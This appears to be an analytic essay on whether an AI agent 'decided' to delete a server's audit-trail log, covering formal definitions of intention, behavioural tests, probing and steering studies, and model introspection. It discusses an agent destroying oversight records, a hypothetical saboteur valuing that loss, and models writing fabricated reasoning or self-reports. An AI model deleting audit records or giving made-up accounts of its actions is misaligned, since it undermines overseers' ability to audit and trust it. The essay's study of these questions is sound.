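*Y* can contain several outcomes because agents often have more than one reason for what they do. A saboteur might value the upload as much as the disk agent does and also value the loss of the audit trail at 4. Deleting the log would then be worth 13 to it.

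| What is certain to happen anyway | Leaving the log alone, for the disk agent (deleting is worth 9) | Leaving the log alone, for the saboteur (deleting is worth 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 7 |
| Free space | 10 | 10 |
| Loss of the audit trail | 7 | 11 |
| Both | 10 | 14 |

The saboteur intended both the free space and the loss, because leaving the log alone is as good for it as deleting the log only if both outcomes are certain to happen anyway. If the loss were worth only 0.5 to an agent, certainty of the free space alone would make leaving the log alone as good as deleting it, and the loss would be a welcome side effect.

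The disk agent and the saboteur both deleted the audit trail, and their command logs might look exactly the same, but only the saboteur intended to delete it.

Ward and colleagues also offer a quicker check using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. In the disk case, a path runs from the deletion through the free space to the fast upload. No such path runs through the loss of the audit trail, because nothing the agent values depends on it.

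### Not knowing and not caring

The disk agent had no information that the log was the audit trail. The definition uses the agent's own beliefs, so an effect the agent doesn't foresee can't be intended. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian.

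Now suppose the file listing had labelled the log "audit trail", and the agent had deleted it anyway because it cared only about the upload. None of the numbers would change, so losing the audit trail would still be a side effect. Many people would find this too lenient. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the nearly certain side effects of what someone directly intends. The longer version of *The Reasons that Agents Act* includes Hal Ashton's example of a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths don't help him get the money, but he is still guilty of murder.

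The definition covers only direct intent, so a company that used it to show that its agent didn't intend to destroy the audit trail would still have to say whether the agent had information about what the file was. The remedy is better information if the agent had no way of recognising the records it deleted, and different priorities or tighter permissions if it had identified them.

### Testing the definition on AI systems

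Nobody can look up what a fast upload is worth to a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition that uses only behaviour. If *M* is the agent's environment and Γ(M) is what the agent does in it, the agent intends an outcome when

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed)

where *Y* again contains that outcome and nothing superfluous. In other words, we make the outcome certain and see whether the agent does something different. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always maximises its expected utility, however the environment changes, and that departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

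Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, if at all, and very simple systems can pass the behavioural test. A thermostat doesn't turn on the heating if the sun is already warming the room, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent. Interpretationists give much the same reply about thermostats.

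The test is more informative for CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train an agent on these levels, and it reliably reached the coin. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin, though they add that, strictly, this shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, was indistinguishable from the first when playing standard levels, but it stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

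Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. In one conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help, since it changed its advice once help was certain.

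In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead, so it had not merely been trying to get the user to name a fruit. In a further version, GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey" and then, once the user had said it, towards "banana". Results like this matter most for the disk case, because freeing space was also only a means to something else.

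Ward and colleagues present these single conversations with a 2023 model as demonstrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model would behave this way. One of them also reveals a flaw in the method. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making C-4, an explosive. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4, because it stopped helping once the user claimed to know already. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have identified what the text was about until the user named the explosive. Or it may have identified the subject from the start, and the explicit mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

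Anyone testing the disk agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a tester guarantees the loss of the audit trail by adding "The audit trail on this server has already been lost" to the prompt. The agent might then become cautious about old logs and stop deleting them. A tester who applied the test mechanically would conclude that the agent had intended to destroy the audit trail, when the prompt had just informed it that one had existed. It would be better to overwrite the log without telling the agent, which would change the outcome but not the agent's information.

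The tester would also need many runs, because sampling alone can change the outcome. Suppose the agent deletes the log in 70 out of 100 ordinary runs, in 66 out of 100 when someone has overwritten it, and in 2 out of 100 when there is plenty of space. Chance typically produces a difference of six or seven between two batches like the first two, so the drop from 70 to 66 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 2 can't plausibly be.

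### Other formal definitions

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which separates intending an action from intending its outcome. On its account, an agent intends an action if it has at least two options and expects this one to be at least as good as the others. By this standard, the disk agent intended the deletion. For outcomes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also ask what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. But they add a requirement that the intended outcome be the best one the agent considers possible.

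This last requirement causes a problem. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points when people watch them. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which scores even more points, though the algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, while Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it intends this only when its recommendation makes a difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner saw part of the problem themselves, remarking that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but that it would be strange to say she intends to.

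They also acknowledge how much the result depends on the way we describe the situation. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can divert it onto a loop where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. If we use separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts it intends to hit him but not to kill him. If we combine the two into a single variable, that person intends to kill him.

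The same choice affects the disk case. If we use one variable, "audit trail deleted", for both the removal of the file and the loss of its records, that variable frees the space, and the agent intended to delete the audit trail. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the person can't imagine one event without the other. The agent had no information connecting the file with the audit trail, so two variables fit it better. But a single variable may well fit the company, which afterwards could hardly think of the file as anything but the audit trail.

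What an agent intended also depends on which alternatives its action is compared with. Suppose that 7 of the 10 points for a fast upload are for the report's arrival and 3 are for its speed. Compared with the slow route, the agent intended the report to arrive fast but didn't intend it to arrive, because it would have arrived either way. Compared with doing nothing, the agent intended both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example about two jobs with the same salary. A man who takes the job that impresses his girlfriend intends to earn the money if the alternative is not working, but not if the alternative is the other job. This isn't a serious defect, since the answer to "Why did you do that?" also depends on what the questioner thinks the person might have done instead. But a claim about what an agent intended should mention the alternatives.

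Cohen and Levesque treat intention as choice with commitment, and their logic also allows an agent to foresee a side effect without intending it. Their approach and Ward and colleagues' test would probably agree on the disk case. An agent committed to freeing space looks for another file to delete if the first deletion fails, but it does nothing about a copy of the audit trail that survives elsewhere.

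The two approaches lead to different conclusions about a fickle agent. Suppose an agent deletes the log to make room for the upload, then starts renaming files for no reason and never uploads anything. By Ward and colleagues' test, it intended to free space when it deleted the log, because that was its reason at the time. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, it never had a proper intention to upload the report, because it dropped the goal without believing the goal was achieved or impossible. Ward and colleagues state that they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, not intentions for the future. An agent can therefore pass their test without having settled anything in advance, and settling something in advance is part of what "decided" means.

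Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic has no utilities and can't express what would have happened otherwise. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) differs even more from the later definitions. It gives intentions equal status with beliefs and desires and doesn't reduce them to either, whereas Ward and colleagues define intentions entirely in terms of what an agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues reply that such systems usually take intention as given and are hard to combine with statistical learning, so they are little help in finding out whether a trained network has intentions.

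*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes measuring commitment with an "intention quotient", which should stay high from some point on and fall significantly only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or the goal is no longer feasible. It also notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention, and that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multi-agent systems, called the search for one "the road to hell".

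### Objections to the test

One objection is that the numbers 10, 9 and 7 don't describe anything in a language model. Observers of animals can start from the drives to feed, flee, fight and mate, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is much less certain which drives language models have, if any.

The disk case requires less than this objection assumes, because the result is the same for any numbers that make the agent prefer deletion, as long as the audit trail itself is worth nothing to it. Let *v* be the value of a fast upload, *c* the downside of deleting the log and *s* the value of the slow route. The agent deleted the log, so *v* − *c* is greater than *s*. If free space is certain, leaving the log alone is worth *v*, which is at least *v* − *c* because *c* is never negative, so the agent has no reason to delete it. If only the loss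 of the audit trail is certain, leaving the log alone is still worth *s*, which is less than *v* − *c*, so the agent still deletes it. The test does require a stable order of preference, which a language model might not have.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) provides some evidence for that worry. It studied language models bidding in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. Giving the models a risk-averse persona increased their use of language about risk by 70 points and moved their bids $1.51 further from that value. Across the experiments, changes in what the models wrote didn't correspond to changes in what they bid. A tester who finds that the disk agent intended to free space may therefore have found something true only of one prompt, and can't confirm it by reading the agent's explanation.

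But a new prompt can also give an agent a new intention, as the instruction about "banana" did for GPT-4. A change of aims counts against the test only when the new wording gives the agent no new reason, such as when someone moves "please" from the start of a request to the end.

Other critics accept that an agent might have the whole structure but deny that this would be enough for intention. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) notes that philosophers usually distinguish intentions from mere objectives by commitment. Commitment of the kind Bratman described saves people from constantly reconsidering everything, though it can make them miss a better option. An ideal agent that worked out the best action afresh at every moment would not need such commitments, so it might have objectives without intentions. This is awkward for Ward and colleagues because their two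 definitions provably agree only for agents that always choose optimally, which are the agents least likely to need commitments.

In the longer version of their paper, Ward and colleagues reply that an agent commits its future decisions when it chooses a whole policy. That reply works for an agent that picks a policy once and sticks to it, but not for one that picks again at every step and happens to pick the same policy. Ordinary usage also seems to favour the critics. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that people distinguish intentions from desires partly by degree of commitment and partly by content, since a person can want a thing, such as a lot of money, but can only intend an action. Ward and colleagues' definition may therefore be closer to what people mean by an agent's purpose than to everything they mean by its intention.

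### What would settle it

Experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could give the disk agent the same task several hundred times, varying only the wording. They would provide free space in some runs and quietly overwrite the log in others. The agent would have the structure that Ward and colleagues describe if, whatever the wording, it almost never deleted the log when there was space, and deleted it about as often as before when the log had been overwritten.

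To test for commitment, the researchers could introduce a slightly better way of making room after the agent had started on another. An agent that plans as people do would often ignore the small improvement and carry on, while one that recalculates at every step would switch. It would also help if changing a state inside the model that seemed to represent the goal changed the action. So far this has been difficult. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that information about an agent's current choice of action was easy to read from its internal activity, but in one test, steering that activity towards a chosen action worked in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering it at random.

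None of these results would persuade someone who thinks intentions require intrinsic intentionality, because the agent could pass every test without its aims meaning anything to it. That disagreement is about what the word "intention" should cover, and the company doesn't need to resolve it to find out whether its agent would have deleted the log if the disk had had plenty of space.

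## When the model settles on an action

If the company establishes that its agent would have left the log alone had the disk had plenty of space, it knows what the deletion was for. But "decided" also implies that the model settled on the deletion at some moment. In the third pass, the model might have settled on the log before it wrote any reasoning, partway through the reasoning, or only when it reached the file's name in the command. There may also have been no such moment.

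Anyone who reads the model's reasoning to find out why it deleted the log needs to know whether the model chose to delete it before or after writing that reasoning. If the model chose before, the reasoning may be a justification for a choice that something else produced.

Researchers who look for the moment when a model settles on an action can make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the choice is predictable, meaning that someone who measures the model's internal activity can tell in advance what it will do. The second is that the measured state causes the action. The third is that the choice is settled, meaning that the model has stopped considering alternatives and its later steps build on the choice. For example, suppose a woman loves fish and orders it at almost every restaurant. Her husband can predict her order before she opens the menu, and her love of fish is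 one of its causes, but she hasn't decided until she has looked at the menu and stopped considering the other dishes.

### Predicting a choice before the reasoning

As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They record the activations at the same point in many runs, label each run with what the model went on to do, and look for weights that separate the two groups. If *x* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights, the probe's estimate that the model will call a tool is

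p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where *w·x* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Researchers keep probes simple on purpose. A more powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself, or memorise its training examples, whereas a simple one can succeed only if the information is already there in an accessible form.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes of this kind on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each task gave the model a user's request and a set of tools, and the model could call a tool or reply without one. The researchers took their first reading just before the model wrote the first token of its reasoning. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen run with a tool call than to a randomly chosen run without one. AUROC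 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

The probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The scores fell soon after the reasoning began, then rose to nearly 1 by its end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched their final predictions more than 80% of the time, and the final predictions almost always matched what the model did. In a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early and final predictions matched less often.

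These results show that the choice is often predictable before the model has written any reasoning, but not what kind of state makes it predictable. Whether a model should call a tool depends largely on whether one of the tools suits the request, and in one of the two sets of tasks, the requests that called for no tool were ones that none of the tools could meet. A state that represented "none of these tools fits" would let a probe predict the choice very well, but that state would only describe the situation, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example. Similarly, if the disk agent's model represented the old log as the largest file, a probe might predict the deletion from that alone.

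Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a method that doesn't need the model's activations. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately, to find the point after which its answer no longer changed. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, averaged over all tasks. When it did change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

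The average hides large differences between tasks:

| What Qwen3-4B had to do | Runs in which the answer never changed | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one tool from a list | 97.7% | 0.21 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 58.6% | 3.59 |
| Write a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 |
| Solve a maths problem with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 |

The first row is of little help with the disk case, though it seems the most relevant to AI agents. The agent in that case uses one tool, the shell, to list the files, delete the log and upload the report, so choosing the shell doesn't determine which of these it will do. The search query is a closer comparison because, like a deletion command, it is the input to a tool. The model's query changed at some point in nearly half the runs, even though the researchers counted sufficiently similar queries as the same.

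The paper's title also claims more than its method can establish. A woman who is interrupted halfway through a calculation and pressed for an answer will give her best guess. Even if her guess matches the answer she later reaches, that doesn't mean she had already settled on it. A stable answer may also mean that there was nothing to settle. Someone who has only one key doesn't decide which key to use, and a model with only one suitable tool may be in much the same position. The model's answer was least stable on the maths problems, where it presumably had to work something out.

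### Changing a choice from inside

To find out whether a state causes an act, researchers have to change the state and see whether the act changes too. One way to do this is steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated their vector from the activations just before the reasoning. If μ₊ is the average over runs in which the model called a tool, and μ₋ the average over runs in which it didn't, the vector is

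v = μ₊ − μ₋

and steering replaces the activations *h* with

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. The size of α determines how strong the push is.

The researchers tried each direction on 100 tasks that they had not used to calculate the vector. They pushed the model towards a call only on tasks where it normally made none, and away from a call only where it normally made one. At the strongest setting, steering reversed the choice in these proportions of cases:

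| Model and set of tasks | Stopped a call the model normally made | Produced a call the model normally didn't make |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they added a vector from an unrelated task, in which a model had to tell true statements from false ones. The activations in that task were of similar size, but the vector reversed no choices. So the results in the table depended on the vector's direction and can't be due merely to disturbing the network.

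Steering also changed the model's reasoning. In one task, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. The model normally wrote that it had no way to play music, and told the user so. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it wrote that the user might want to hear the song, that the volume tool was the one available, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". It then called the tool with that value, although the user hadn't mentioned the volume and setting it wouldn't have played anything.

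Another user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Normally, the model called a search tool straight away. When it was steered away from the call, it wrote at length about whether the tool needed the state as well as the city, then asked the user for more information.

To see how common such reasoning was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare the texts with and without steering. On the When2Call tasks, both judges agreed on the label for 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they labeled the reasoning as having invented support for the call, such as a fact or a wish that the user never expressed. When steering stopped a call, the new reasoning more often hedged and repeated itself.

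So the company can't be sure that a sensible explanation in the disk agent's reasoning is correct. The model might have written about the lack of space even if something else had led it to delete the log. But the examples show only that a model can write reasoning to fit a choice researchers imposed on it, not how often models write reasoning to fit a choice when nobody interferes.

The steering results also don't show that the state before the reasoning caused the act. The researchers calculated the vector from that early state, but they added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the push may have worked partly by changing the reasoning. Their figures suggest it did. With reasoning turned off, the strongest push produced a tool call in 29% of the When2Call cases, compared with 62% with reasoning on, and stopped one in 18%, compared with 49%. If the reasoning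 only reported a choice that was already fixed, turning it off should have made little difference.

Adding the vector also left many choices unchanged, including nearly all of those in one test in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Even if a vector separates two kinds of runs, adding it may not turn one kind into the other.

### When the reasoning makes a difference

A model's written reasoning can cause its action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that drive cars or control robots from camera images. These models usually write their reasoning before producing an action. The researchers replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version and left the image and the model unchanged. The models' F1 score for navigation, a measure of accuracy in which 100% is perfect, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Replacing the reasoning should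 have had little effect if it had been only a commentary.

Lin and colleagues also trained models to produce the action first and explain it afterwards, so the explanation couldn't affect the action. These models performed better than the ones that reasoned first, though the two groups also differed in their training. The disk agent writes its reasoning first, so every token of the deletion command depends partly on that text.

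A model's written reasoning can guide its action even if the model chose that action before it started writing. Suppose a shopper decides at breakfast to buy fish, writes it on her list and follows the list in the shop. If someone swaps her list for another, she may come home with the wrong food. This would show that the list guides her shopping, but not that she made her decision while writing it. To find out whether a model makes its choice during the reasoning, researchers need to compare its state before and after.

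*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) makes this comparison with Qwen3-8B. The model followed a conversation among several people and had to choose, at a given point, whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text of the conversation, so the activations revealed little about the choice beyond what was in the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

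They then trained the same model to choose immediately, without reasoning. In this version, a probe could predict the choice from the prompt with a score of 0.997, against 0.621 from the text alone. The point at which a choice becomes readable therefore depends on how developers train and set up a model, not only on the kind of network.

The probe's high score after the reasoning may only reflect a choice already written in the text, for example when the reasoning ends by concluding that the assistant should stay silent. Mendi and Bent therefore also changed the reasoning. Cutting it short altered many choices, and filling the gap with neutral text of the same length altered even more. Without reasoning, this model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and disturbing the usual format made it more likely to do so again. Removing the reasoning therefore exaggerates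 how much its content matters. To measure the content's effect, they kept the first half of the real reasoning and compared the resulting choices with those made after the neutral text. The choices made with the real half were closer to the original ones, an effect they describe as modest but statistically reliable.

Another of Mendi and Bent's results resembles the early stages of a decision. Before the reasoning, the probes were best at reading what kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as correcting a false claim or supplying data. This information faded as the reasoning went on, while the choice of whether to speak became readable near the end. Perhaps the model first represented what the conversation lacked and only then settled whether to speak. They acknowledge that their probe results are correlations, which can't show that the first state led to the second.

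These results seem to conflict with those of Esakkiraja and colleagues, who found that the choice was readable in another Qwen3 model before it did any reasoning. The tasks may explain the difference. A request usually makes it obvious whether a tool fits, but a model may need to work out whether an interruption would be useful. The contrast Datta and colleagues found between tool choice and maths fits this explanation. If it is right, the disk agent probably did not settle on all its actions at the same stage. The request made an upload the obvious first step, so there was little to settle in the first pass. Choosing which file to delete was harder, and the model may well have settled that later, if it settled it at all.

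### The choice or the next word

Models often mention options in their reasoning that they later reject. The disk agent might discuss the temporary folder before it turns to the log. Just before it writes "temporary folder", its activations have to contain whatever it needs to write those words. Someone who found the temporary folder represented there could easily mistake it for the model's choice.

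Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the option a model would mention next from its final answer by training a separate probe to predict each from the same activations. They used artificial puzzles with several possible answers and took their readings just before the model first mentioned a wrong answer. They included only runs in which the model hadn't yet mentioned the right answer but eventually gave it.

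With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe identified the next option in 96.6% of 353 runs, compared with 23.4% by chance. The second identified the final answer in only 22.1%, compared with 18.6% by chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different company, gave similar results of 86.7% and 24.0%. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point to 85.7% one token before it.

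Han and colleagues tested whether the second probe was too weak by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected this signal even at a tenth of its full strength, so it wasn't unable to detect anything at all. But the model may store its answer in a form quite unlike the artificial signal, so the probe's poor score doesn't show that the answer was absent.

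Han and colleagues also found a counterexample to their own result. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions and used probes that could draw on everything the model had written so far. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, with the probes beating their baselines by about 63 and 23 percentage points respectively. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option by letter.

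On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. So the probe wasn't simply detecting facts about the question. It may have detected a mistaken belief about the subject rather than a commitment to an answer, but the two are hard to tell apart in an exam, because anyone who believes that B is correct will answer B.

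The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and took readings at different points, so nobody knows which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to run a matched comparison, but some of the probes didn't train properly.

Their warning applies only indirectly to the earliest readings that Esakkiraja and colleagues took. The model was then about to write the first word of its reasoning, not a tool call, so the next word can't explain the prediction. The warning applies more directly to readings taken while a model is comparing options, which is when one would look for the disk agent's choice of a file.

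In a further experiment, Han and colleagues took one layer's activations from just before the model mentioned one option and used them to replace that layer's activations where it was about to mention another. The model then mentioned the first option 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random point in the same text. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no replacement. So a state can strongly affect what a model writes next without visibly affecting what it finally does. The researchers regard this experiment as exploratory and draw no conclusion about what causes the final answer. Their earlier attempt to steer that answer directly had failed in all 400 cases.

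Some models represent words well before they write them. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite a 2025 paper from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which found that Claude plans a rhyming word before it completes a line of poetry. Predicting the next word can't explain this, because the model still has to write the rest of the line, so it is better evidence of planning than a reading taken one token ahead. But planning a word is different from settling on it, as the "hat" and "cat" couplets that Williams discussed illustrate.

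### Whether a model can report its intention

The company could ask the agent whether it meant to delete the log. A person could usually answer from what Anscombe called practical knowledge. A model can always write an answer too, but the answer matters only if it depends on something that happened inside the model when it produced the command.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested this by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's own reply. In the next turn, Lindsey asked the model whether it had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

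He then repeated the conversation, but added a vector representing bread to the model's activations before the point where "bread" appeared. In some cases, the model then answered that the word was intentional and gave a made-up reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching vector made the model less likely to describe the word as an accident. Adding it later, while the model processed the question, had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended on activity from before the word, which is where an intention to say it would have been.

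This is evidence that a model's report can track something inside it. If the model had judged only from the text, "bread" would have seemed just as odd in both versions. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model is checking an intention or a prediction. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism for checking whether a word matches what its earlier activity predicted. That would be a good way to tell whether it wrote the word, because its predictions normally produce its words. People can make the same check when they listen to a friend and notice whether the last word was the one they expected, although they didn't choose it.

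The researcher wrote "bread" both times, so the model's report was false whenever it claimed the word as its own. A report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about who wrote the word. The model also made up the reasons it gave, much like the reasoning about the volume for "Baby Shark". Even if its "yes" depends on an internal state, we shouldn't assume that the explanation after it does.

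The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. In a related experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might add a concept to their activity. Even under the best settings, the same two models detected and named the added concept only about 20% of the time, and he describes the ability as highly unreliable. These were 2025 models, and later ones may differ.

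If the company asks the disk agent in the same conversation whether it meant to delete the log, a "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the model's earlier activity had favoured the command. If it asks whether the agent meant to delete the audit trail, a "yes" is much weaker evidence. Nothing in the earlier passes identified the log as the audit trail, so there was probably no state under that description for the answer to track. The agent might agree simply because it issued the command. The company could ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation and compare the answers. If it gives the incident report to the model in a new conversation, the model has no earlier activity to check and can only judge whether the story sounds plausible.

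### How to test for a moment of settling

One proposal is to measure how decided a model is by its uncertainty about the first token of its answer. Vera (2026) tried this in *Intention Collapse* with Mistral-7B on 200 school maths problems. When the model reasoned first, its uncertainty fell from 1.42 bits to 0.37, and its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 53%. But the measure did little to predict which individual problems the model would get right. It also covers only one token, and a model can be nearly certain how its next sentence will begin without having settled how it will end.

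It would be more informative to see where whole runs end up. Researchers could take the reasoning from the disk agent's third pass, restart the model after each sentence, and let it finish 100 times from each point. Unlike Datta and colleagues, they would let the model complete its reasoning before it acted. The results might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Where the runs restart | Runs that delete the log | Uncertainty about the outcome |
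|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| After the third sentence | 65% | 0.93 bits |
| After the fourth sentence | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| After the last sentence | 99% | 0.08 bits |

With 100 runs, chance typically moves a figure of 60% by about five points, so the rise to 65% may be due to chance. The jump to 97% is too large to be due to chance, so the fourth sentence may be where the model settles on its action. Because the words of the reasoning come from random draws, the model might settle at a different point on another run, or choose another file.

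A jump in predictability wouldn't be enough to show that the model had settled the question, because a settled question should also resist reopening without good reason, as intentions do in Bratman's account. To test for this, the researchers could add either a note that clearing the temporary folder would free slightly more space or a note that the log is the audit trail, and vary whether it came before or after the fourth sentence. If the fourth sentence settled the question, the note about space should affect the choice when added before that sentence but hardly at all when added after it, while the note about the audit trail should still change the choice when added after it. If both notes changed the choice at every point, nothing had settled the question. If neither ever did, the model was probably following a fixed habit, and the question may never have been open.

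To find the cause, the researchers would look for a state that appears with the fourth sentence. They would have to show that a probe predicts the choice better from this state than from the text alone, and that the probe isn't just detecting which file the model will mention next. Then they would change the state just after the fourth sentence, make no further changes, and see whether the model deletes a different file. They would use a vector from an unrelated task as a control, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did.

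Finally, the state would have to guide what the agent does next, so removing it should make the agent less likely to look for another file after a blocked deletion. The probe and steering experiments on tool calls, conversations and puzzles couldn't test this, because each task ended with a single choice. Most also used models with 4 to 20 billion weights, since outside researchers can examine the activations of open models but not those of large commercial ones. Developers could run the full experiment on their own agents.

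The share of runs that delete the log might rise by only a few points with each sentence, from 60% to 99%, so that no single sentence settled the action. The incident report would then be wrong to imply that the model chose at a particular moment, but that alone wouldn't make "decided" the wrong verb. People sometimes realize they have made up their minds without knowing when they did, and we still say they decided.

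## Who acted when a model proposes, software executes and a person approves

The log stayed on the disk until the harness ran the command to delete it, no matter when, or whether, the model decided to delete it. A company that supplies models could therefore claim that its model has never deleted anything, because a model only proposes actions and other software carries them out. If that is right, the incident report is wrong to attribute the deletion to the model, even if the model did decide on it.

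### Whether a model only ever proposes

The supplier argues that the model never does anything to a disk, because doing something to a disk means executing an operation on it, and only software outside the model executes operations.

But an administrator who types the same command doesn't execute it either. She presses keys, and the operating system removes the file. If only whatever takes the last step acts, she didn't delete the file, and a tenant who pays by bank transfer didn't pay the rent, because the bank's computers moved the money. People routinely act through instruments and other people, so the fact that something else takes the last step doesn't by itself show that the model did nothing.

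We still don't count everything that follows from a person's words as her act. If the administrator writes to a colleague suggesting that he delete the old log, and he thinks it over and deletes it, then he deleted it and she suggested it. Unlike the operating system, the colleague could have said no. The outcome depends almost entirely on the request when the executor runs whatever it receives, but it also depends on the executor's judgement when the executor uses its own.

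The harness in the disk case is much more like the operating system than like the colleague, because the company's rules allowed any shell command in the log folder. If the model had named a different file there, that file would have been lost instead. The administrator still counts as deleting files even though the company can withdraw her access to the server, so its power to withdraw the model's permission doesn't rule out that the model acted too.

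People usually learn the results of their acts, but a model may not. The disk agent's harness returned a result, but another harness might queue commands and run them overnight, after the session has ended, when no result can reach the model. People can also act without learning the result. Someone who posts a cheque may never learn that it arrived, but she has still paid the bill. Without the result, an agent can't notice a mistake and repair it, which is a good reason to return results but not a reason to deny that the agent did anything.

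A person can also often stop halfway. An administrator can cancel a deletion that takes several minutes, but the disk agent's model can't, because it computes nothing between its request and the harness's reply. However, an archer can't call back an arrow either, and we still say the archer shot it. The power to stop matters more when we ask who should have prevented the loss, and in the disk case the people with that power worked for the company.

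The supplier's claim is true if "the model" means the trained network alone and "doing" means executing. It is false of the AI agent, which includes the harness that executes the commands. A company that sells only the network can fairly make the claim about its product, but one that runs the whole agent can't use it to deny that its agent deleted the log.

### Five versions of the deletion

What happens between the model's command and any change to the disk affects which verbs are accurate. In each version below, the model selects the log's name and writes a complete command to delete it, and the agent is assumed to meet the tests for having settled a question. Anyone who thinks machines never settle anything can read "the agent decided" as "nobody decided".

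| What happens to the command | Who prepared the act | Who decided what | Who deleted the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness runs it automatically | The model | The agent decided to delete an old log | The agent |
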